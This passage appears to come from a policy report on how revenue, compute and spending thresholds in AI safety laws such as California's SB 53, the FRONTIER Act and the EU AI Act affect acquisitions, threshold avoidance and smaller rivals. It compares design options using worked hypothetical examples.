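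Companies also adjust deals to stay below the notification threshold. *Stealth Acquisitions and Product Market Competition* found an unusually large number of deals just below it. One method is the earnout, a later payment that depends on how the business performs after the sale and can keep the declared price down. The threshold rises every year, and CLS Blue Sky Blog's *Stealth Acquisitions and Product Market Competition* (2021) points out that the vast majority of American mergers now go unreviewed.

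Other structures are more elaborate. In 1987 the British construction company Beazer wanted to take over Koppers, an American chemical and construction company. HSF Kramer's *When Is a Transaction That Avoids HSR a Transaction for Avoidance* (2026) describes how Beazer bought $14.8 million of Koppers shares, just under the $15 million threshold, and formed a partnership with two financial institutions. None of the three partners held half of the partnership, and it was too new to have a regular balance sheet, so it did not meet the law's size test for buyers.

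AI companies can also look small on their balance sheets. American merger law tests the size of the companies in some deals by their reported assets, and *Competition Enforcement and Accounting for Intangible Capital* (2024) notes that these tests count only the value shown under standard accounting rules. A laboratory's trained models and research methods may add little to that value. But the company-size test does not apply to the largest deals, so low reported assets would not hide the sale of a leading developer from regulators.

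In *Identifying the Real Effects of the M&A Market on Target Firms*, Berger, De Angelis and Grullon (2023) found that firms near merger-review thresholds limited their growth and paid out spare cash to attract a takeover bid. The effect was stronger at firms whose managers stood to gain from a sale.

### Which companies California counts together

California's SB 53 counts a developer's revenue together with that of its affiliates, a method called affiliate aggregation. In the text that Counsel Stack reproduces, an affiliate is anyone who controls the developer, is under its control, or shares an owner with it, even through a chain of other companies. Banking law treats Dodd-Frank's $10 billion threshold in a similar way, so a bank can't escape the threshold by splitting into several smaller banks.

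Alder, the hypothetical laboratory with a large model and $150 million in revenue, has only light duties on its own. Its position after various deals would be:

| What happens to Alder | Revenue that counts | Alder's duties |
|---|---|---|
| It stays independent | $150 million | Light |
| Cedar, the retailer with $80 billion in revenue, buys it | $80.15 billion | Full |
| Birch, the software company with $600 million, buys it | $750 million | Full |
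| Cedar buys a 20% stake but gains no control | $150 million | Light |
| A fund that controls a $2 billion hotel chain buys control of Alder | $2.15 billion | Full |
| Cedar licenses Alder's technology and hires its researchers | $150 million | Light |

Birch is exempt today, but if it bought Alder, its group would include a large frontier developer. Alder would have to publish a safety framework and, in its reports on new models, summarise its assessments of catastrophic risk, which Baker Botts lists among the extra duties of large developers.

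The definition gives no percentage at which a stake becomes control. An investor with 30% of the shares and a veto over the budget might have control even if a passive investor with 45% might not. Cloud companies that invest billions in AI laboratories have good reason to settle whether a stake would give them control before they sign.

The test is also unclear about mid-year purchases. If Cedar bought Alder in July 2027, the test would use revenue from 2026, when the two companies were unaffiliated. The wording seems to include Cedar's 2026 sales, since Cedar would be an affiliate by the time anyone applied the test, but Alder's lawyers could argue that Cedar was not an affiliate in 2026.

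### Selling instead of crossing alone

A revenue threshold can make a sale more attractive because a large developer already has a safety framework, a compliance team and auditors. Let S be what a startup is worth as an independent company and B what it is worth to a buyer, both before compliance costs. Let K_S and K_B be the value today of all the future compliance costs that each would bear because of the startup. The owners gain by selling when

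B − K_B > S − K_S, or K_S − K_B > S − B.

Without the law, they would sell only if B were larger than S. With it, they may sell even if the startup would be worth somewhat more on its own.

Suppose a startup heading for $600 million in sales would pay $10 million a year to comply alone, while a covered buyer would pay only $2 million a year more than it does now. If investors subtract ten dollars from a company's value for each dollar of yearly cost, K_S is $100 million and K_B is $20 million. The law then increases the gain from selling, relative to staying independent, by $80 million. For a startup worth $6 billion, that is about 1.3% of its value, which is less than buyers and sellers ordinarily disagree by on price. If complying alone cost $416,000 a year, the highest of the chatbot estimates for New York's bill, the increase would be at most $4.2 million.

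The choice of buyer may be more important for competition. Suppose two startups each have a model above the compute threshold and $300 million in revenue. If they merge, their combined revenue crosses the $500 million threshold and they take on $100 million in extra costs. If one of them sells to a large developer instead, the extra costs are $20 million. The revenue threshold discourages both deals, but it has a much stronger effect on the merger that might create a stronger challenger.

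Both startups could also stay independent and pay no compliance costs until they outgrow the exemption. An exemption therefore encourages startups well below the threshold to stay independent, but makes independence less attractive to those near it. Under a compute threshold with no revenue test, like Europe's, a startup with a large enough model has the full duties regardless of who owns the company, so it could save money by selling itself as soon as it trains the model.

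### Licensing the technology and hiring the staff

Several large companies have obtained a startup's technology and people without buying the startup. In March 2024, Microsoft hired most of Inflection's staff, including its chief executive, Mustafa Suleyman, and licensed its technology. Amazon made a similar deal with Adept that June, and Google with Character.AI in August. The startups continued to exist as separate companies.

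Competition authorities in Europe treated the Inflection deal as a merger in substance, but none of them stopped it. Britain's Competition and Markets Authority ruled in September 2024 that it could review the deal, then cleared it because Inflection was not a strong competitor. The European Commission also considered it a merger, but the deal fell below the EU's turnover thresholds, and the member states that had asked the Commission to review it withdrew their requests after a court limited such referrals. Germany's cartel office took a similar view of the hiring but lacked jurisdiction because Inflection did too little business in Germany. In the United States, the Federal Trade Commission reportedly began looking into whether Microsoft had structured the deal to avoid notification.

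This kind of deal may help a company avoid merger review, but it does little to help it avoid a safety law. Microsoft's revenue is hundreds of times California's threshold, so it is subject to the full duties for any frontier model it trains with its new staff. The startup keeps its exemption, but it has lost most of the people who could train another large model.

No one has shown that a threshold in a safety law caused an AI deal. The three deals of 2024 came before any duties under the European or state laws applied. Inflection had trained a model at about Europe's threshold, and negotiators had agreed on that figure three months before Microsoft's deal, but the timing is not evidence that the threshold motivated the deal.

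Few AI developers are near the revenue threshold, so the best evidence may come from the board papers and emails that competition authorities collect when they examine a merger. These would be useful if they show owners weighing the cost of crossing a threshold against an offer to buy the company.

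## Which designs limit avoidance and protect smaller rivals?

Besides raising or lowering a threshold, lawmakers can divide the duties among several thresholds, delay them for companies that have just crossed one, or let a regulator make exceptions. Each choice affects how much developers gain by staying below a threshold, which dangerous models the law doesn't cover, and how much a growing challenger has to pay to comply.

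### The theory of exemptions

Economists call lighter rules for smaller firms "tiering". Brock and Evans (1985), in *The Economics of Regulatory Tiering*, gave an early formal argument for it. In their model, regulators tax firms for the harm they cause, but collecting the tax costs both the firm and the agency money. If compliance costs large firms less relative to their size, switching from uniform to tiered rules may benefit some people without making anyone worse off.

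Keen and Mintz (2004), in *The optimal threshold for a value-added tax*, asked how much a business should sell before it has to register for the tax. They began with a simple rule that treats firms' sizes as fixed and weighs the tax revenue against the cost of collecting it. A similar rule for AI safety would cover a developer whenever its duties prevent more harm than they cost. Suppose the duties cost each developer $10 million a year and the regulator another $2 million, and prevent five cents of expected harm per dollar of the developer's sales. The threshold should then be:

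$12 million ÷ 0.05 = $240 million in sales

If the duties prevent only two cents of harm per dollar of sales, the threshold rises to $600 million. This calculation assumes that harm grows with sales. That may be roughly true of a chatbot's everyday mistakes, but it is not true of a model that could help someone build a weapon.

Firms can change size, however, and Keen and Mintz also considered the inefficiency from taxing firms above and below the threshold differently. Lawmakers therefore have to weigh the compliance costs an exemption saves against the harm it leaves unregulated and the distortion it causes at the threshold.

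Kaplow (2017), in *Optimal Regulation with Exemptions*, shows that this trade-off can have surprising results. In his model, each unit of output causes harm of h_N at an exempt firm and a smaller amount, h_R, at a regulated one. Firms are exempt if they produce no more than q_E. Suppose the government raises this limit slightly. A firm that was only just willing to be regulated, at a larger output of q_R, now cuts its output to q_E. The harm it causes changes by

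h_N q_E − h_R q_R.

The firm saves its compliance costs but loses an equal amount of profit on the output it cuts, because it was indifferent between complying and cutting output. Only the change in harm matters for this firm, so higher compliance costs do not necessarily justify a higher exemption.

A developer that would otherwise train a model with 1.48 × 10^26 FLOP might stop at a threshold of 10^26 to avoid the duties above it. If harm is proportional to compute, the smaller, unregulated model does more harm than the larger, regulated one only if the duties would have reduced harm per operation by more than about 32%. Kaplow describes a case in which no firm ends up regulated and the rule does good only because the largest firms shrink to avoid it.

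Kaplow's model fits AI poorly in one respect, because an AI system trained with 10^26 FLOP may be able to help with a biological weapon just as well as one trained with 1.48 × 10^26. If so, a developer that stops at the threshold avoids the safeguards without preventing any harm. Kaplow also holds prices constant and sets competition policy aside, so his results cannot show whether an exemption helps smaller rivals.

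He acknowledges that exemptions can attract harmful activity. He cites evidence that American production shifted to new small plants, which inspectors rarely visited, and that this contributed to worse air quality. AI customers who want fewer safeguards could similarly move to exempt developers.

### Several small steps

A law can reduce the distortion by introducing its duties gradually. Suppose 100 developers each plan one training run, and without a law the sizes of these runs would be spread evenly on a logarithmic scale from 10^25 to 10^27 FLOP.

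One law imposes duties costing $10 million at 10^26 FLOP. Another divides them into five packages costing $2 million each, which start at one, two, three, four and five times that amount. With the same profit formula as in the earlier compute example, and the same price of $100 million for a run of 10^26 FLOP, the results are:

| Per 100 developers | One $10 million step | Five $2 million steps |
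|---|---|---|
| Developers that trim their runs | 8.5 | 13.4 |
| Average profit each of them gives up | $3.1 million | $0.65 million |
| Total profit given up by trimming | $26.5 million | $8.7 million |
| Total compute given up | 1.9 × 10^26 FLOP | 2.1 × 10^26 FLOP |
| Developers with all the duties | 41 | 13 |
| Total compliance spending | $415 million | $265 million |

With five steps instead of one, more developers trim their runs, but the total loss of profit falls by two-thirds because many small cuts reduce profit less than a few large ones. The largest cut is 32% with a single step, while with five it is 17% at the first step and 8% at the last. The total compute given up hardly changes.

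Some of the savings come from weaker safety protections, because only 13 developers have all the duties instead of 41. To apply the full duties at 10^26 FLOP, lawmakers would have to start the steps lower, for example at 2 × 10^25, and cover smaller companies.

The figures depend on the assumed spread of training runs and on the assumption that the duties can be split into equal packages. A safety framework may be hard to divide this way, since a developer that does a fifth of the work of securing its models can't expect a fifth of the protection. The figures also leave out customers' losses from weaker models and any harm the duties prevent.

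Small steps can still discourage growth. Kaplow quotes Braguinsky, Branstetter and Regateiro, who suggest in a study of Portugal that employment-protection costs, each small in itself, may gradually build up and slow growing firms. A developer that looks several years ahead will consider the cost of all five packages, even if no single one would change its plans.

Light duties below the main threshold can also make the jump in duties smaller. In an International Monetary Fund working paper, Wei and Wen (2023) study countries where small firms pay a tax on sales and larger ones pay a tax on profits. A very low sales tax gives firms more reason to hold down their sales to keep paying it, while a high one leads more of them to leave the official economy. Similarly, heavier reporting duties for startups in California's light tier would reduce what they lose by crossing $500 million in revenue,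 but might persuade some of them to build on another company's model instead of training their own.

### The FRONTIER Act's three levels

The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026), a bill that Representative Jay Obernolte put forward in July, would use several levels nationwide. All of them require a model trained with more than 10^26 operations. The higher levels depend on revenue and AI development spending over the previous 36 months, including those of affiliates:

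| Level | Revenue over 36 months | AI spending over 36 months | Duties added at this level |
|---|---|---|---|
| Frontier developer | Any | Any | Transparency reports; incident reports within 72 hours |
| Large | More than $50 million | At least $1 billion | Published safety framework; yearly compliance audit; registration; regular summaries of internal-use risk |
| Very large | More than $5 billion | At least $10 billion | Continuing assessment by a licensed verifier, with a report at least every six months |

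Among the hypothetical companies, Alder, the well-funded laboratory, would be a large developer if its revenue stayed at $150 million and its research spending at $1.4 billion for three years. California gives it only light duties. Cedar, the retailer, would also be a large developer, but its $2.1 billion in AI spending over three years would keep it well below the top level. Birch would be exempt because its model is too small.

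The revenue test for large developers is so low that it would exempt few laboratories with $1 billion to spend. A company with about $17 million in annual revenue and $333 million in annual spending would just meet both tests. A $10 million compliance bill would equal 60% of that revenue but only 3% of that spending, so whether the company could afford to comply would depend on its investors.

Adding up three years of spending makes the test harder to avoid. A company that postpones a $20 million purchase by a month only delays crossing the threshold by a month. A company that spends a steady $340 million a year would have to cut its spending by about 2% and keep it at that level to stay under the threshold.

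Some of that cut could come from safety work, because the bill counts spending on security and evaluation towards the threshold. A company spending close to $1 billion could stay below the threshold by testing its models less. Leaving safety spending out of the total would remove that incentive, but companies would then have a reason to label ordinary research as safety work.

The bill's definition of an affiliate also seems to contain a mistake. It mentions only control through an intermediary, so read literally, it might leave out a parent company that owns a laboratory directly. California's definition covers both direct and indirect control.

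Startups in the lowest level would face more legal risk than they do in New York. The bill allows penalties of up to $1 million per violation per day for any frontier developer, so reporting an incident ten days late could cost up to $10 million. The Office of Rep. Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* says the Commerce Secretary could also suspend any frontier developer's model that poses an imminent catastrophic risk. This power would cover a dangerous model from a company with hardly any revenue, but not one trained with less than 10^26 operations.

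A new official, the Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security, would have to review the compute, revenue and spending thresholds at least every two years. The official could raise them, with any increase taking effect at least 180 days after publication, but could not lower them. Startups could therefore plan without worrying that the department would suddenly extend the duties to them. Large developers could not burden their rivals by persuading the department to lower a threshold, but they could lobby it to raise the top threshold and exempt themselves.

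The rule makes less sense for dangerous abilities that take less and less compute to build. The bill directs the official to consider improvements in algorithms, but these are usually a reason to lower a compute threshold. Only Congress could extend the law to efficient new models trained with less than 10^26 FLOP. According to the summary, the bill would also stop states from adding their own duties on transparency, audits and incident reporting for catastrophic risk, so California could not close the gap by lowering its threshold.

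### Delaying the duties

Some laws delay a company's new duties after it crosses a threshold. Under France's 2019 PACTE law, which applied from January 2020, many duties begin only after a firm has stayed at or above the threshold for five calendar years in a row. If it falls below for one year, the count starts again.

The rule gives growing firms time to prepare, and a firm that hires a few people during a good year no longer takes on lasting costs. Firms could also avoid the duties in a new way, by dropping to 49 employees once every five years. The delay applies to compulsory profit-sharing but not to works councils, which still gain their full powers after 12 months at 50 employees. Askenazy and colleagues attributed similar costs to the two requirements, so the reform probably removed only part of the reason to stay at 49.

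It is too early to judge the reform's full effect. A firm that reached 50 employees in 2020 would not have taken on the delayed duties until 2025, so studies of the first few years cannot show what firms do when the delay ends. The reform also switched many thresholds to a headcount based on social-security records, so a smaller spike at 49 employees could come from better counting instead of the delay.

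Giving companies time to comply after they cross a threshold makes crossing less expensive, but only a long delay does much to reduce the incentive to stay below it. At a 10% discount rate, a permanent cost of $10 million a year reduces a company's value by $100 million. A five-year delay cuts that loss to $62 million, and a one-year delay cuts it only to $91 million.

A five-year delay is too long for an AI safety law, because developers would have replaced most of the models by the time their duties began. The FRONTIER Act gives a company only 90 days after it first becomes large to publish a framework and hire an auditor, except in the first year after the law passes. A startup might struggle to find a qualified auditor that quickly. Lawmakers could require incident reports and basic security immediately but allow a year or two before the first audit, because an audit requires a framework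 that the company has already used for some time.

### Relief for mid-sized companies

The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), the Digital Omnibus on AI, extends some of the relief for small firms to "small mid-cap" companies, which have outgrown the official definition of a small or medium-sized business. They can use a simplified form for technical documentation and adapt their quality-management systems to their size. The Commission's first proposal already included this extension, and it changed little during negotiations, according to Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* (2026).

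A related package for other EU laws has the same purpose. The European Parliament's *Simplified rules for small “mid-cap” companies* describes that purpose as avoiding "cliff-edge situations" when companies grow. The Commission defined a small mid-cap as a company with fewer than 750 employees and either turnover of up to €150 million or assets of up to €129 million.

The AI Act now extends its lower cap on fines to larger companies. This makes the jump in the maximum fine smaller and moves it to a higher turnover, but does not remove it. For many breaches, the maximum is €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher for large companies and whichever is lower for small and medium-sized ones. Leaving aside the limits on staff and assets, a company used to lose the lower cap at €50 million in turnover, where its maximum fine rose from €1.5 million to €15 million. The cutoff is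 now €150 million, where the maximum rises from €4.5 million to €15 million.

The limit may soon be higher in other laws. Negotiators provisionally agreed in June 2026 to set it at 1,000 employees and either €200 million in turnover or €172 million in assets, according to The Brussels Times' *EU deal to expand small business support to mid-sized firms*. MLex's *New 'small mid-cap company' category backed by EU lawmakers in committee* (2026) reported in July that the full Parliament would vote in the autumn. The AI Act refers to the Commission's 2025 definition, so the higher limit might not apply under the Act.

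The relief mainly helps companies that build high-risk systems, such as software that screens job applicants. A European startup with a model above 10^25 FLOP still has the full duties.

### Combining tests with "and" or "or"

When a law applies only to companies that exceed both of two thresholds, a company can avoid it by staying below whichever is easier, as Nvidia did with the first American limits on chip exports. If exceeding either threshold triggers the law, the company has to stay below both to avoid it.

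Rules that join thresholds with "or" are therefore harder to avoid and cover more of the dangerous models, but they also cover more small companies. Suppose a startup has $20 million in revenue and a model trained with 2 × 10^26 FLOP. A law that requires both high compute and high revenue would exempt it from the heavier duties, but a law that requires only one of them would not. An "or" rule would also cover a software company with $600 million in revenue and no large model, even though it may have nothing to test.

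A rule that combines model size with financial tests avoids some of these problems. Anthropic's proposed scope covers developers that have a large model and either high AI revenue or high research spending. The model requirement leaves out ordinary software companies, and the spending test covers rich laboratories that have few sales. A developer can still avoid the rule by keeping its compute below the threshold, so that threshold needs to be low enough to cover efficient models. The financial tests would still protect most startups if the compute threshold were low.

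The choice of measures matters as much as whether a rule joins them with "and" or "or". Revenue and total spending are hard to reduce, while a company can easily change how it classifies a research project. An "and" rule covers only companies that meet every condition, so if one condition is easy to manipulate, adding a second, more reliable one does not help.

### Thresholds that follow the leaders

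Kumar and Manning (2025), in *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count*, forecast that a law applying to runs within a factor of ten of the largest would cover a steady 14 to 16 models a year. They call this kind of relative threshold "frontier-connected".

Such a rule lets the leading developer influence its rivals' duties. Suppose the leader plans a run of 2 × 10^27 FLOP, which would set the threshold at 2 × 10^26. A rival just below that threshold would be exempt, but the leader could bring the rival under the law by using slightly less compute for its own run, which would lower the threshold.

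In the compute example, a 1% cut would cost the leader about $100,000 in profit, a 5% cut $2.6 million and a 20% cut $46 million. The leader could therefore cheaply impose duties on a rival within a few percent of the threshold, but not on one much further behind. It would gain only if the rival lost enough business because of the duties, which is doubtful if the duties cost a few hundred thousand dollars.

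The leader could influence the threshold more easily by keeping its training compute secret, because a regulator that relied on public estimates might set the threshold too low for months after the leader had moved ahead. Confidential reports to the regulator would help. Basing the threshold on the average of the three largest developers' runs would also weaken any one company's influence. If the three runs were the same size, a developer that cut its run by 5% would lower the threshold by less than 2%.

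The regulator could publish the threshold as a fixed number each year, so that developers would not have to guess how large their rivals' next models will be. This would suit duties meant to detect new abilities in the most advanced models. Duties meant to control known dangers need a minimum threshold that stays the same even when the leading developers advance.

### Exceptions in both directions

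Under Article 52 of the EU's AI Act, a provider can contest the presumption that a model above 10^25 FLOP poses systemic risk. When it notifies the Commission, the provider can argue that the model "exceptionally" poses no such risk because of its specific characteristics. If the Commission finds the arguments insufficient, the model remains subject to the extra duties. If the Commission has designated a model below the threshold, the provider can ask it to reconsider after six months, but only with new, detailed reasons.

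A simple example shows how exceptions reduce the incentive to avoid the threshold. Suppose the duties cost $10 million and a model above the threshold has a 30% chance of being exempted, after legal and testing work that costs $500,000. The expected cost above the threshold is:

$0.5 million + 70% × $10 million = $7.5 million

Now suppose that a model just below the threshold has a 40% chance of being designated anyway. The developer's expected cost below the threshold is then $4 million, so crossing it adds only $3.5 million. With a threshold of 10^25 FLOP, the largest planned run that a developer would shrink to stay below it falls from 2.7 × 10^25 to about 1.95 × 10^25 FLOP. The chances are invented, but any realistic chance of designation below the threshold makes stopping there less attractive.

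Case-by-case decisions also carry risks. *Discretionary Exemptions from Environmental Regulation*, a study from the research institute Resources for the Future, concludes that exempting firms with high costs can improve welfare if the regulator is well informed and acts in the public interest. A regulator influenced by industry can use the same power to allow too much pollution. In AI, a large developer can afford better lawyers and more tests to support its arguments, while a startup may accept the duties without contesting them.

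The Commission could reduce this advantage by publishing its reasons for accepting or rejecting each argument, with confidential details removed. A startup with a similar model could then rely on the earlier decision. Clear criteria for designating smaller models would also help developers plan, although very precise criteria would give them a new threshold to stay below.

Checks on what companies actually do can also limit avoidance. *When Firms Learn to Game the Rules* (He, 2026) found, in an entirely synthetic simulation, that combining randomised audits with checks on harm reduced the share of firms just inside a legal limit by 3.2 percentage points without increasing the expected number of audits.

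### Duties that grow with the company

A law can avoid a sudden jump in cost at the threshold if the cost starts at zero there and rises with size. Suppose developers had to spend 1% of their revenue above $500 million on outside testing. A developer with $501 million in revenue would spend $10,000, one with $600 million would spend $1 million, and one with $1.5 billion would spend $10 million. No developer would lose money by growing slightly past the threshold.

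Each extra dollar of sales would still bring in a little less profit, so large companies would have slightly less reason to grow. Likewise, in the worked example, a duty that added 2% to the cost of every operation above 10^26 would lead developers well above that level to use about 2% less compute.

Regulators' fees are the easiest cost to scale to a developer's size. New York and the FRONTIER Act both make large developers pay for administration. If five companies with $50 billion each in revenue and one with $600 million divided a $6 million bill equally, each would pay $1 million. If they divided it in proportion to revenue, the smallest would pay about $14,000.

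Safety work itself is harder to scale down for small developers, because a small laboratory needs almost as much security as a large one to protect an equally dangerous model. The EU's omnibus regulation lets smaller providers of high-risk systems adapt their quality management to their size but still requires the same level of protection.

A government that wants small developers to do this work could refund part of the cost instead of exempting them. Refunding $416,000 a year, the highest chatbot estimate for New York's bill, to ten small developers would cost about $4.2 million a year. The refund could shrink gradually as a developer's revenue grew, so that its costs wouldn't jump at another threshold. This would protect smaller rivals while keeping their models under the rules, but taxpayers or larger developers would have to fund it, and the government would need to check that companies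 weren't overstating their costs.

### Comparing the designs

The options differ most in what they do about small companies with dangerous models:

| Design | Avoidance | Coverage of risky models | Effect on challengers |
|---|---|---|---|
| One compute threshold | Strong incentive to stop just below | Misses efficient and distilled models | The full cost arrives at once |
| Several small steps | More developers trim, but by less | Full duties start later unless the first step is lower | Costs rise gradually |
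| Long delay after crossing | Weaker incentive, but firms may dip below to restart the count | Poor, because models change quickly | More time to grow |
| Two tests joined by "and" | Companies choose the easier test to stay below | Misses companies that are low on either measure | Exempts the most challengers |
| Two tests joined by "or" | Companies must stay below both | Broad | Covers more startups |
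| Relative threshold | Hard to aim for | Drops older models that are still dangerous | Exempts companies far behind |
| Presumption with exceptions | Stopping below is a less certain escape | Can include dangerous small models | Less certainty and more legal work |
| Duties that grow with size | No cliff | Depends on keeping safety standards the same | Low costs for small companies |

No single design does well on all three, but some work well together. A low compute threshold could trigger cheap duties, such as reporting incidents and publishing basic information, which would hold back only developers planning training runs slightly above the threshold. More expensive duties could begin in steps for developers that also have high revenue or spending, measured over several years and across affiliates.

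This combination would still give only light duties to a startup with little money and a very dangerous model. A regulator would need the power to designate that model for stricter duties after tests show what it can do, and the regulator could pay for the extra safeguards if the startup can't. Without that power, lawmakers would have to lower the financial thresholds for every company just to cover that startup.

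The thresholds also need to rise when training becomes more expensive or safety work proves unnecessary, which would help challengers. The compute threshold needs to fall when dangerous abilities can be achieved with less compute, so that efficient models stay covered. A year's notice is reasonable for ordinary changes, but designation would have to work faster because a dangerous model may be ready long before the next review.
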